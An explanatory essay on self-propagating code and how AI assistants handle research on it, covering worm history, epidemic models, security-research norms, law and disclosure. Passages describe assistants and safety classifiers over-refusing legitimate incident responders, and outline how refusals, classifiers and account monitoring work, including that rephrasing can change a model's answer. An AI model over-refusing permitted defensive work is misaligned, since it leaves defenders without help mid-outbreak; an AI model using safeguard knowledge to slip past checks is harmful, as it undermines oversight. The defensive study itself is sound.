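# How AI assistants should handle legitimate research on self-propagating code

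## What self-propagating code is and who studies it

Self-propagating code is software that copies itself from program to program or from machine to machine. Computer viruses and worms are the best-known kinds, and both have troubled computer users since the 1980s. Defenders have to study them to work out what a new worm does, write the pattern that security software will use to recognise it, and train the people who will face the next one. Many defenders now use AI assistants for this work, meaning the general-purpose chat and coding systems from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies also try to keep their assistants from helping anyone build a worm. That aim conflicts with helping defenders, because an account of how a worm spreads can be useful both to someone cleaning it up and to someone planning another, which is why security professionals call such knowledge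 dual use.

### Programs that copy themselves

The broadest term is self-replicating program, which covers any program that produces a copy of itself, harmless or not. The purest example is the quine, a program that takes no input and prints its own text. Douglas Hofstadter coined the name in the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. A quine uses one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as data, because a program that contained its whole text in quotation marks would have to be longer than itself. Here is an English version: write out the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "write out the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:". Following the instruction reproduces it in full. A theorem of computability theory guarantees that every general-purpose programming language has quines, and programmers compete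 to write the shortest. A quine displays its copy on the screen, but nothing runs that copy.

Biologists have gone further and built programs whose copies do run. In Tierra, a system by the ecologist Thomas Ray, small programs live inside a simulated computer, where processor time serves as energy and memory as raw material. Copying errors produce variants, which compete with each other. Starting from a single ancestor, Ray got tens of thousands of self-replicating types, some of them parasites on the others. The programs cannot spread beyond the simulated computer because only it can execute their machine language. On an ordinary machine, Ray (1996) pointed out, they are only data, as inert as a word-processor file.

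Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown built Avida on the same principle at the California Institute of Technology in 1993. Its organisms copy their own instructions one at a time into new memory. *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* explains that they get extra processor time, and so reproduce faster, when they perform tasks such as adding two numbers. *avidaR*, a paper on a software library for querying a database of digital organisms, lists many topics that researchers have used such organisms to study, including the evolution of sex, cooperation and complexity.

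A virus is code that spreads by inserting copies of itself into other programs or files. It cannot run alone. According to the glossary entry *virus* from NIST, the US standards agency, somebody has to run the host program before the virus becomes active. A worm is a program that spreads copies of itself between machines without anyone's help. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) distinguished the two in almost the same way, and the distinction has held up fairly well since.

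The definition of self-propagating code is unclear at the edges. Spafford (2003), in *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, observed that ILOVEYOU, an email program from 2000, needed a person to open it, which makes it closer to a Trojan horse (a malicious program in disguise) than to a worm. Fred Cohen's formal 1983 definition of a virus is so broad that, on Spafford's reading, it would include compilers and text editors. Copying alone is a poor test of danger. The first programs called "worms", which researchers at Xerox PARC built in the late 1970s, did useful work across a set of cooperating machines.

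Whether self-propagating code is a classroom exercise or an emergency depends on where the copies can run and whether the owners of those machines agreed to it.

### Morris, WannaCry and Shai-Hulud

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the Internet, which then had about 60,000 machines. The federal appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in *United States v. Morris* (2d Cir. 1991) said the goal was to demonstrate how weak network security was. Morris meant the worm to use little computing time and to avoid accumulating on machines that already had it. But Morris designed it to copy itself onto such machines anyway one time in seven, and badly underestimated how often it would encounter them. Copies accumulated until machines slowed down and crashed.

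The Morris worm infected an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 machines, or 5 to 10 percent of the Internet then. Each affected site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 on the clean-up. The court sentenced Morris to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

The methods for stopping the worm came from people who analyzed its code. Sites across the country captured copies that night. Administrators did not know whether the program was also quietly altering or destroying files, and they could find out only by analyzing it. Reynolds describes teams at Berkeley and MIT translating the captured program back into readable form and sharing results as they worked. Spafford recounts that the Berkeley group had published interim steps to halt the spread by five the next morning, and that a simpler method from Purdue followed that evening. Within 48 to 72 hours, the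 worm was gone from most machines.

WannaCry, which spread in May 2017, combined a worm with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment to restore them. According to TechTarget, each newly infected computer searched its network for others with the same weakness and infected them. A worm like this can therefore infect an office's computers without anyone there clicking on anything.

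The worms of 2025 and 2026 spread differently, through packages, the ready-made components that largely make up modern software. Developers download packages from public registries, and the largest registry for JavaScript is npm. In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud began to spread through npm. It stole passwords and access keys from developers' machines, then used them to publish infected versions of other packages those developers maintained. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, reported more than 500 infected packages.

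By the definitions above, Shai-Hulud is something of a hybrid, since it inserts its code into other people's packages as a virus would. People reasonably call it a worm because the infection can continue without anyone being tricked any further. Developers routinely install packages, often through automated systems.

A wave of self-propagating code in November 2025 hit almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site, in under 24 hours, as CyberScoop reported. Another wave followed in May 2026. ChainDrop began on 4 August 2026 with one maintainer's account. By the next day it had reached more than 430 packages with two billion monthly installs between them, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). The count later rose to 1,381 infected versions of 868 packages, according to TechRadar's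 *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. By October, the title of a newsletter post, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026), seemed a fair description of the year.

### Why spreading is a special danger

In most computer crime, reaching more victims takes the attacker at least a little more work. With a worm, it takes almost none. After the initial break-in, as Trent puts it, the attacker's hands come off the keyboard. The damage keeps growing even if the author is asleep, regrets releasing the worm, or is in custody. An author's modest skill or small budget is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a working worm will do.

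The person who writes a worm also doesn't choose its victims. Morris's worm reached universities, military sites and medical research facilities. ChainDrop started from a storage library and spread to packages associated with the delivery company Deliveroo, the photo-editing firm Picsart and the data company Qlik, because the stolen keys happened to give access to them. Someone who releases a worm against a company they hate is in practice also attacking its suppliers and customers, and their suppliers and customers in turn.

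Authors of self-propagating code also cannot call it back once it is released. When Morris saw how fast his worm was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, and the two sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill it. The worm had clogged the network, so the message arrived too late to help. Some sites had disconnected to protect themselves, which also slowed the official fixes.

Code and infected packages from an outbreak now outlast it. Akamai, the internet infrastructure company, found that what appeared to be the source code of Shai-Hulud was in public repositories the day after the May 2026 wave began. In September, after a gap of 111 days, the security firm Aikido detected a previously documented Shai-Hulud payload in four new npm releases, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*. Victims can also restart an outbreak themselves. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud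 victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) relays cases from the incident-response firm Sygnia in which companies had published infected packages to their customers and also used them internally, so restoring a rebuilt system could bring the worm back.

Self-propagating code can do damage even when nobody intends it. If the court's account of Morris's purpose is right, he wanted to make a point about security but did as much damage as a vandal. An assistant that considers only whether a user means well therefore misses much of the risk, because whether the code could escape matters at least as much.

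### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Defenders borrow their basic model of spread from epidemiology. *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025), an introductory text, sets it out for diseases such as flu, which leave no lasting immunity, and remarks that it applies equally well to computer viruses. The model sorts machines into two classes, infected and susceptible. Two numbers drive it:

- b, the infection rate: how many other machines an infected machine infects per day while nearly all the others are still susceptible.
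- g, the clean-up rate: the fraction of infected machines that defenders clean per day.

Write i for the infected fraction of all machines. New infections arrive at the rate b × i × (1 − i), because an infected machine achieves something only when it meets one that is still susceptible. Clean-ups happen at the rate g × i. The infected fraction therefore changes each day by roughly

b × i × (1 − i) − g × i.

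Early in an outbreak, i is tiny, so (1 − i) is close to 1 and the expression is approximately (b − g) × i. This is positive when b is larger than g and negative when b is smaller, so an outbreak grows only if b/g exceeds 1. *Analysis, Prediction, and Control of Epidemics* (2021), a survey of such models, calls this the epidemic threshold and connects it to the basic reproduction number, the average number of new infections that a single case causes.

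If b = 0.6 and g = 0.2 per day, a machine stays infected for five days on average (1 divided by 0.2) and infects 0.6 others each day, so the ratio is 3, well over the threshold. Infections grow at 40 percent a day, compounding continuously, and double about every 42 hours, so ten infected machines become roughly 550 in ten days. Left alone, the outbreak levels off when two thirds of all machines are infected, because so few susceptible machines remain that new infections only replace the ones being cleaned.

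Suppose that defenders protect a fraction p of the machines in advance by patching the flaw that the worm uses. Each infected machine then infects 3 × (1 − p) others. This ratio falls to 1 when p is two thirds, and above that the outbreak shrinks, though perhaps slowly. With 70 percent of machines protected, the ratio is 0.9 and infections take about five weeks to halve. With 90 percent protected, they halve in five days. Defenders can also stop the growth without changing p, by cleaning infected machines faster. If they cut the average infection from five days to less than 40 hours, g rises above 0.6 and the outbreak stops growing.

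The model above treats a cleaned machine as susceptible again, which fits the companies that restored their own infected packages. If a machine is also patched when it is cleaned, it can't be reinfected, much like the machines repaired in 1988. Models that include patching, such as the one in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, have the same threshold of 1. But patching helps mostly when it is done early. In the worked example, if machines are patched only as fast as they are cleaned, the worm still infects about 94 percent of them before it dies out.

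The textbook model assumes that every machine can reach every other, which *A Computer Virus Propagation Model Using Delay Differential Equations* (2014) calls a totally connected network. Real networks are uneven, and the model fits data on real viruses badly. Viruses have tended to persist for a long time at very low levels. According to *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, the simple model can reproduce this only if the ratio is almost exactly at the threshold, which is unlikely to happen by chance for one virus after another. Uneven networks offer a better explanation. Package registries are extremely uneven. The library where ChainDrop began, keyv, has around 127 million downloads a week, while most packages have almost none. Protecting a random two thirds of packages would therefore work poorly if it missed keyv.

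### Who needs help, and with what

Incident responders, who have to find what a worm has affected and remove it, have the least time. In a fairly typical example of the work, CISA responded to the first Shai-Hulud wave by advising organisations to check every package their software relies on, including indirect dependencies, search for stored copies of infected versions, return to releases from before 16 September 2025, replace all developers' credentials, and watch for suspicious network traffic. An assistant can read the logs and package lists, identify entries that look bad, and help decide what to do first. Responders also have to ask how the worm spreads between systems. An attacker could ask the same question, but responders need at least a general answer to know which keys to cancel.

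Malware analysts take apart malicious programs to learn what they do, as the Berkeley and MIT teams did in 1988. They need an assistant to read hostile code and explain it. These requests are hard for any automatic safeguard to handle because they contain part of a real worm, but the analyst already has the worm and needs help understanding it.

Detection engineers write detection rules, the patterns security software uses to recognise a known malicious program or behaviour. A good rule catches the worm without flagging anything else. This is hard with Shai-Hulud because, as Sygnia noted, it searches for secrets with the same techniques that legitimate scanning tools use, so a rule based on scanning alone would constantly flag legitimate software. The engineer wants help finding traits unique to the worm and then testing the rule against harmless programs.

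Teachers and students mostly want the definitions, the history, and explanations of why a quine is possible and how an outbreak grows, all covered above. If a student asks for a program that demonstrates replication, a quine or a simulation will usually be enough. People have wanted to show classes a real virus since at least 1983, when Cohen wrote one as a demonstration for a security seminar. Cohen called it the first computer virus.

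Epidemic modellers need mathematics and simulations. In their programs a "machine" is a row in a table and an "infection" changes a 0 to a 1. They may ask which network structure lets a worm spread fastest, because this is the same question as which machines to protect first. An assistant can answer it without explaining how to break into a machine.

For artificial-life researchers, the difficulty is mainly vocabulary. Someone extending Avida will ask for organisms that replicate, mutate and compete, perhaps for parasites that exploit their neighbours, and will mean all of it literally. An assistant has to notice that the code does copy itself, but inside a simulated computer.

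A smaller group, including the Toronto researchers who built an AI-driven worm in 2026, studies worms by building them in closed laboratories. Nearly everyone else who studies worms would have no use for a new working one.

### How an assistant comes to refuse

An AI assistant's refusal can have more than one source. During safety training, developers show the model examples of requests to answer and requests to decline, and reward it for telling them apart. The resulting judgement is part of the model itself and applies to everything in a conversation. Surface features, such as the word "worm" in a question about Avida, can lead it to refuse wrongly.

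Many developers pair the model with a safety classifier, a separate AI system that reads the request, the answer or both, and blocks anything it classifies as dangerous. A classifier can cut off an answer that the model would otherwise give. Its job is usually narrower than the model's, and it has to check every message quickly, so its designers must choose how many legitimate requests to block in order to catch more bad ones.

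The slowest layer is account-level monitoring, in which automated systems, and sometimes human reviewers, look at what one account has done over days or weeks. They can spot a worrying pattern that a single question wouldn't show, such as forty questions about how worms choose their targets alongside a list of some company's servers. The developer can then warn the user, restrict the account or close it. A history of months of ordinary defensive work can also count in a user's favour, but only if the developer has set up monitoring to consider it.

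Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, generally have only their training as a safeguard, since whoever runs the model decides whether to add a classifier or monitoring. With a hosted assistant, a responder who gets a refusal during an outbreak often cannot tell whether it came from the model or a classifier. Rephrasing the question or explaining the task may change the model's response, but a classifier trained to block a whole class of content may block the request again however good the explanation. If the request was legitimate and should have been answered, the refusal is an over-refusal, and the responder has to look for the answer elsewhere while the worm keeps spreading.

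## What security research has counted as legitimate

Refusing a request is a mistake only if the request was legitimate, and people in the security field were arguing about what counts as legitimate decades before AI assistants existed. Most of their rules came from specific disputes, usually between antivirus companies and academics or journalists, and some of those disputes were never fully settled.

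### Permission for the first virus

On 3 November 1983, Fred Cohen had the idea for the virus he wrote for Leonard Adleman's seminar, and he had a working program after eight hours. Testing it was harder to arrange, because all the department's professors, students and administrators shared one computer. Adleman recalls in WeLiveSecurity's *Professor Len Adleman explains computer virus term* (2017) that the chairman replied "Sure, why not?" when asked to allow the test.

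In the experiments described in *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984), Cohen took the precautions of carrying out every infection by hand, giving the virus no harmful function, building in traces so that it could not spread unnoticed, and disinfecting the files afterwards. In five trials, the virus gave Cohen full control of the system in half an hour on average, and once in under five minutes. It infected even the files of people who knew that the experiment was under way.

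The administrators responded by banning all further security experiments on the machine, including work that would have helped them, such as extra logging to track viruses. Cohen then spent months negotiating to repeat the tests on other kinds of system. He offered to let staff watch everything, but the security officer would not read the proposals, and administrators would not release even sanitised logs.

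Two later requests went better. In July 1984 Cohen got two weeks on a Univac computer whose security model controlled how information moved between levels of secrecy. The hosts set the machine aside for the experiment, with its own disk, terminal and accounts, and about ten people, including security officers, came to see the result. In August another site let Cohen measure how its users shared programs. A few users accounted for most of the sharing, so protecting them would greatly slow a virus. Cohen got this finding, probably the most useful one for defenders, without running a virus.

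Cohen thought the bans on experiments were self-defeating because attackers would ignore them, so they would stop only legitimate work. This is a good argument against banning all experiments, but it doesn't help much in deciding which ones to allow. The antivirus industry soon had firm views on which experiments were acceptable.

### Writing viruses in class

In 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course called Computer Viruses and Malware, in which students would write viruses. John Aycock, who designed it, argued that anyone who wants to stop viruses professionally should be able to write one. Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) rejected this view as thoroughly wrong-headed. Graham Cluley of the antivirus firm Sophos told Times Higher Education (*PC virus course is 'likely to backfire'*, 2003) that everybody in the field found the idea appalling.

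AVIEN, a network of antivirus developers and corporate users, objected to the University of Calgary's virus-writing course in a statement that appears in Help Net Security's *AVIEN Reaction on Computer Viruses University Course*. It argued that doctors don't create new diseases to understand old ones, and that the Internet already offered plenty of viruses to dissect. It also warned that a student's virus might escape and that, even if none did, the course would teach students that virus writing is respectable. AVIEN objected to students creating new viruses, but not to their handling dangerous code. It suggested that Calgary instead teach them to take apart real malware, capture live viruses on an isolated network, and write safe programs that demonstrate a weakness without reproducing.

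Calgary kept the course and set up a special laboratory to prevent the students' code from escaping. *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) describes the lab, which took many of its rules from Canadian guidelines for biohazard labs. The room had brick walls, one door, two cameras and no outside network connection. Nobody could carry a phone, laptop or disk past a strip of bright tape on the floor, and Aycock made sure that students saw him leave his own phone behind it. The students' code ran inside simulated computers. Any malicious or self-propagating program also had to contain a safety mechanism that stopped it from working outside the lab machines or after December 2003.

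Aycock and Barker mainly argue that none of this is enough, because the lab's locks do nothing if a student does the assignment at home. They therefore spent roughly the first fifth of the course on law and ethics, before anyone entered the lab. Students signed a contract drawn up by the university's lawyers and could log in only in pairs, with each partner responsible for what the pair did. Outside reviewers assessed the plan, and Cohen was among the people who commented on it. Aycock and Barker acknowledge one fairly serious gap, which is that if a virus escaped, the university had no sure way to reach the right people at antivirus companies quickly.

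The other objection, that writing viruses teaches nothing useful, is harder to settle. George Ledin of Sonoma State University disagreed with it. *Teaching Viruses and Worms* (Schneier, 2007) quotes him comparing programming to a surgeon's clinical experience, which no book can replace. Schneier, a prominent security writer, supported the course Ledin taught that spring and pointed out that no student had written a virus for it. That defence no longer applied to a later class, which asked students to devise their own malware. *Virtual Virtues* (Bohemian, 2008) describes six students presenting their final projects in that class.

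Newsweek covered Ledin's class in August 2008. According to Infowarrior's *College class teaches virus-writing*, a mailing-list copy of the article, critics compared Ledin to A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology to North Korea, and managers at some security companies vowed not to hire the students. In Datamation's *Malware how-tos part of computer science class*, Ledin answered that virus writers didn't need the course. Randy Abrams of the antivirus firm ESET largely agreed, saying that any student past the first few programming courses should be able to write a virus, so class time spent on it was worthless. Both men thought the course would teach attackers little, but they disagreed about whether it taught defenders anything.

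Ford and Allen (2008), in *Malware teaching considered harmful?*, found no study that had tried to measure the benefit of having students write viruses. They taught malware at the Florida Institute of Technology, where students promised in writing not to create any. Their students experimented with harmless programs that each illustrated a feature of malware, and used simulations to see how it spreads and how well various defences work. Exam results were good. Ford and Allen accepted that writing a live virus would probably hold students' attention better, and saw this as a real advantage, but judged that the risks outweighed it. They knew of no damage from Calgary's virus-writing classes, and thought the industry's complaints had mostly given such courses free publicity.

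The courses continued after the controversy. When Calgary added one on spam and spyware, it got a warmer response than the virus course had, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*. Sonoma State University's *Professor George Ledin* shows that Ledin was still teaching malware in spring 2018, with Aycock's textbook on the reading list. The industry never persuaded universities that students must not write viruses, but at Calgary, at least, it did get safeguards in the form of a locked room and a signed contract.

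### Writing viruses to test products

The antivirus industry resisted more successfully within its own field. In August 2006 the American magazine Consumer Reports announced that it had created 5,500 variants of known viruses to test 12 antivirus products, according to Virus Bulletin's *Test company creates malware* (2006). Antivirus programs at the time relied heavily on signatures, which are detection rules for known viruses, and the magazine wanted to see how the products handled unknown ones. Its publisher explained in Datamation's *AV vendors flip over CU's dummy viruses* that signatures always arrive a little late, so a good product also has to predict new viruses.

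John Hawes of Virus Bulletin asked why any responsible person would add to the glut of viruses. Eckelberry's *More on ConsumerReportsGate and the state of testing* relayed antivirus researcher Joe Wells's view that competent testing bodies did not create viruses and that doing so would cast doubt on their ethics.

Harley (2006) pointed out in an open letter that nobody outside knew whether the 5,500 files worked. Amateur testers had a long record of producing "viruses" that could not replicate. Suppose that 1,000 of the files were duds. A product that caught every working virus and correctly ignored the duds would score 82 percent, while a product that flagged every file would score 100. Harley instead recommended a retrospective test, in which the tester stops updating a product, waits, and then tries it on real viruses that have appeared since. Those viruses are new to the product, and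 the tester doesn't have to make any.

The magazine also had defenders. Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote in the institute's *NewsBites* (2006) that the vendors should stop complaining and thank Consumer Reports for the free research. Seltzer (2006), who had run a retrospective test, described a flaw in it in *Ethics and Virus Testing*. Waiting longer gives the tester more new viruses, but the product is older by then, and buyers want to know about the current one. Seltzer also considered the industry's outrage selective, arguing that people treated publishing ways to exploit software flaws as honourable work, even though it had done far more damage to bystanders than virus research had.

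Seltzer has a point about inconsistency, and exploit research eventually got its own rules, including coordinated disclosure. But Harley's side won on testing. Vendors and testers founded the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO) in 2008, and it adopted principles that, according to eWeek, forbid creating new malware purely for a test, with some qualification. Harley himself had been less strict: he would not say that research never required writing replicating code, and he preferred to let each researcher decide.

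The rule also left the meaning of "creating" open to dispute. AMTSO (2016) sets out arguments for and against counting various borderline cases as creation. One is putting an existing virus in a new wrapper, which changes the file but not the program inside. If the virus spreads by copying the whole file, the tester has arguably released a new variant into the lab. Another case is using a ready-made kit to generate samples, whatever they do when they run.

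### The argument over good worms

Some people have wanted to go much further and release worms that repair the computers they reach. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Many machines stay unpatched however long a patch has been available.
2. A worm would reach those machines sooner than their administrators will.
3. Self-copying is a neutral technique, so a worm that repairs machines does good.
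4. No ordinary program would do the job as well.
5. The owners' consent matters less than the repair.

Hardly anyone disputes that patching works poorly. Schneier (2008), in *Benevolent Worms*, grants that it is in a terrible state but still calls the proposal to distribute patches with worms stupid.

The second premise was tested in August 2003, when a worm called Welchia spread quickly to Windows machines through the same flaw as another worm, Blaster. Welchia tried to remove Blaster and install Microsoft's patch. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), it brought web services on 50,000 US Navy and Marine Corps PCs almost to a standstill. A Navy official quoted in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) called it an unintentional denial-of-service attack, meaning one that floods a network with traffic until it stops working. Time's *Attack Of The World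 Wide Worms* attributed the trouble to too many PCs on one network downloading the patch at once. In September, according to Naraine's *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* (2003), the worm temporarily crippled the system that the State Department used to screen visa applicants.

The Navy had spent weeks testing the patch and was about to install it, as a careful administrator of 50,000 machines would. Welchia's author knew none of this. Route Fifty reasonably took the incident as a lesson in patching faster, while Weaver (2003), writing to a security mailing list that week, hoped the Navy's experience would end the idea of defensive worms.

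Vesselin Bontchev, then a researcher at the University of Hamburg, had already challenged the third premise in a 1994 conference paper, *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, which collects objections from an online forum on viruses. Bontchev agrees that self-copying is ethically neutral in itself, but sees a problem in running self-copying code on strangers' machines. A virus's author loses control of it on releasing it, as Morris did, and cannot test it beforehand on every system it will reach. Antivirus software cannot reliably tell a good virus from a bad one. An attacker could add something harmful to a virus that people had learned to welcome, and irresponsible virus writers would claim to be doing research. Bontchev notes that some were already quoting Cohen to support that claim.

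Schneier's objection is simpler and perhaps stronger. Good software distribution lets people choose what they install, stop an installation partway, remove the software later and know what is on their machines. Each of these features makes a worm worse at spreading, so a programmer who keeps improving a worm as a way to deliver software will end up with something that isn't a worm.

The fourth premise has the least support. Bontchev examined several viruses meant to be helpful, including one that compressed files and one that encrypted disks, and found that ordinary programs did each job better. The encrypting virus was practical only with its automatic spreading turned off. Fourteen years later, WeLiveSecurity's *Less worms than leeches* (2008) likewise objected that nobody had yet found a job that needed a worm. Cohen thought useful viruses were possible and offered $1,000 for the first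 clear example, but he had not paid out when *Are There Good Viruses?* described the offer.

Two readers who replied to Schneier defended the fifth premise. One compared an unpatched server to a house fire, which the owner has no right to let burn. The other argued that a good worm would reach only machines that a bad one would have infected anyway. The Navy's case counts against both arguments, because its administrators were already fixing the problem and the worm's repair did more visible harm there than the missing patch had.

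Bontchev did allow one exception, since self-copying software can pass all the tests if it goes only where an owner has actively invited it, proves its identity cryptographically, leaves other programs alone and stops on command. The paper's best example is an antivirus package that copies its own updates to every PC on a company's network. That is a virus by Cohen's broad definition, though hardly anyone would call it one. Bontchev concluded that the two camps were largely arguing about different things under the same name.

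### Isolation, vetted sharing and stand-ins

These disputes led to some working habits that most professionals share. They run live malware only on machines cut off from everyone else's. Calgary's room was an elaborate example; malware analysts today are more likely to use a simulated computer with no route to the Internet. Professionals also build in limits in case isolation fails, as Calgary did with its expiry date.

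Professionals pass samples only to people they have reason to trust, because a sample of a worm is a working copy of it. In the Consumer Reports dispute, Wells's side thought the magazine should never have made the viruses, but still wanted another bona fide tester to receive copies and check them. AMTSO now maintains a secured collection of real samples, which AV-Comparatives uses for some of its product tests, according to its *Certification Tests*. This practice has weakened where source code is already public, as it was with Shai-Hulud.

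Security professionals are expected to use a harmless substitute for real malware when one will do. The best known is the EICAR test file, named after the European Institute for Computer Antivirus Research. The 68-byte file does nothing malicious, but antivirus vendors have agreed that their products should react to it as if it were a virus. Grooten (2018), in *Throwback Thursday*, explains that such a file mattered most when the majority of malware copied itself, because a real sample could then escape during a routine check. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares testing with real viruses to setting fire to the office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

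AMTSO's *Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018) lists what the file can show: whether the product is installed correctly, what it does when it finds a virus, and which warnings appear. The file cannot show how many real viruses the product would catch. The researcher Sarah Gordon argued in 1995 that the file removed the need for simulated viruses in the jobs it suits.

Formal ethics review came late to the field. The Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapted the principles of American medical research ethics to computing. It kept respect for persons, beneficence (weighing likely harms against benefits and reducing the harms) and justice in who bears the risks. It added respect for law and public interest, which includes being open about methods and answerable for results. University review boards had often approved computer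 research with little thought because it had no human subjects in the usual sense. The Menlo Report recommended that they consider whether the work could harm people, including those who never took part.

The chairman's approval in 1983 would probably not have met that standard. Cohen reports consent from administrators, but doesn't mention asking the people whose programs the virus infected. The report is guidance and isn't directly binding, but conferences have given it some force by asking authors about ethics before accepting papers.

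### What the law allows

Under most laws on malware, whether making it is a crime depends on the maker's intent. Article 6 of the main international treaty, the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime (the Budapest Convention), requires member states to punish people who make, sell, obtain or distribute a program designed primarily for computer crime, if they act without right and intend it to be used for such a crime. The article's second paragraph excludes work done for other purposes, such as the authorised testing or protection of a computer system. States may opt out of much of the article. The United Nations convention on cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, contains a very similar provision and a similar exclusion.

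British law has no such exclusion. Parliament added section 3A to the Computer Misuse Act 1990 in 2006, and it took effect in England and Wales in 2008. Anyone who makes a tool intending it to be used in a computer offence faces up to two years in prison. So does anyone who supplies a tool *believing* that it is likely to be used that way, even if they don't want it to be. This worried researchers, because almost any published security tool will reach a criminal eventually. Guidance for prosecutors softens the rule by telling them to consider, among other things, whether the tool has a substantial legitimate use. A 2015 amendment extended the offence to people who obtain a tool to use in a computer offence themselves. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a statutory defence for researchers, but this concerned finding and reporting flaws,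 not writing malware.

Japan made creating a virus a crime in 2011, punishable by up to three years in prison even if the maker never releases it. The offence requires that the maker had no legitimate reason and meant the program to run on someone else's computer against that person's intentions, so a researcher who infects only lab machines should be safe. The boundary has still been disputed in court. In January 2022 the Supreme Court acquitted a web designer whose site used visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted a man who had used generative AI to help make malware.

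The United States has no federal law against simply writing a virus. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, under which the government convicted Morris, deals with unauthorised access and damage. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to use it against good-faith security research. The policy defines this as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to make such systems safer. Someone who released a worm today to prove a point about security, as Morris did, would struggle to meet the requirement to avoid harm. The policy gives no protection from state prosecutors or private lawsuits.

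### What carries over to an assistant

An AI assistant gets some text, perhaps a file, and perhaps a claim about who is asking. It cannot inspect a laboratory or witness a signature, so the norms it can best apply are those that depend on what someone wants rather than who they are. One is the antivirus industry's old complaint that people shouldn't make a new virus if an existing one, a harmless stand-in or a simulation would do. Applying it takes only a clear idea of the task. For example, someone who wants to know whether a company's antivirus software is switched on needs the harmless EICAR test file, whoever they are.

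The distinction between studying malware and making it applies to AI assistants nearly as well. Even Calgary's fiercest critics wanted students to dissect real viruses, so explaining a sample that a user already has is the kind of work that was accepted in every dispute above. Requests to *modify* a sample are harder to judge because they raise the same problems that AMTSO ran into.

An assistant can recommend isolating the code on a closed network, but it can't confirm that the user has one. Aycock and Barker did not consider locks and cameras enough without contracts, partners and a teacher who dropped in several times a week. Their argument applies even more strongly to an assistant, because a user's claim to be working in a sandbox provides none of these safeguards. This hardly matters for harmless code, but one false or careless assurance could lead to the release of a working worm.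 Built-in limits such as Calgary's expiry date don't solve the problem, because a user can remove them.

Somebody outside the conversation has to check vetting and consent, which is the idea behind verified access. Legal tests of intention are similarly hard for an assistant to apply, because a court examines a person's purpose afterwards, with evidence from both sides, while an assistant has to respond straight away. Britain's supply offence depends on how likely it is that someone will misuse what is supplied, and the request can at least help an assistant judge that.

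These limits probably hinder legitimate users less than one might expect. Ford and Allen taught whole courses on how malware works, how it spreads and how to stop it, to students who had promised not to write any.

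## Publishing research on worms

Researchers who study something dangerous have to decide how much of it to publish. For ordinary software flaws, the standard procedure is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell those who can fix the flaw before they tell the public. This suits a single flaw in one company's product, but often no one company is responsible for fixing a new way for worms to spread. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues described a worm driven by an AI model and deliberately left out parts of its design. They had to work out most of the rules for doing so themselves.

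### How coordinated disclosure works

A typical case runs like this:

1. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, meaning the company or project responsible for the software, with enough evidence for the vendor to reproduce it.
2. The vendor confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and starts work on a patch. If the vendor doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many vendors' products, a neutral coordinator can step in.
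3. The researcher keeps quiet for a fixed period, commonly 90 days.
4. The vendor releases the patch along with an advisory, a short public notice that tells users which versions to replace.
5. The researcher publishes the technical details, often a few weeks after the patch so that users have time to install it.

If the 90 days pass without a patch, the researcher usually publishes anyway. Vendors know this from the start, so they have a reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to make 90 days the norm after 2014, though it allows only seven days if attackers are already using a flaw. The CERT Coordination Center, which the US government founded in response to the Morris worm, has long used 45 days. These deadlines are compromises between vendors, who want more time, and users, who are exposed in the meantime.

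The main alternative is full disclosure, which means publishing everything at once. Its supporters point out that vendors used to leave privately reported flaws unpatched for months or years, and that public embarrassment pushed them to write patches. Attackers may already know about the flaw, in which case secrecy protects only them. Users who know about it can at least switch off the affected software. The main objection is that many attackers who would never have found the flaw themselves can use it before a patch exists. Coordinated disclosure gives the vendor a head start but keeps the threat of publication.

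*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains why publishing software flaws after a delay tends to help defenders. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users with little effort. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the same flaw unaided, so they learn less from the publication than it might seem. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that the same is true in other fields.

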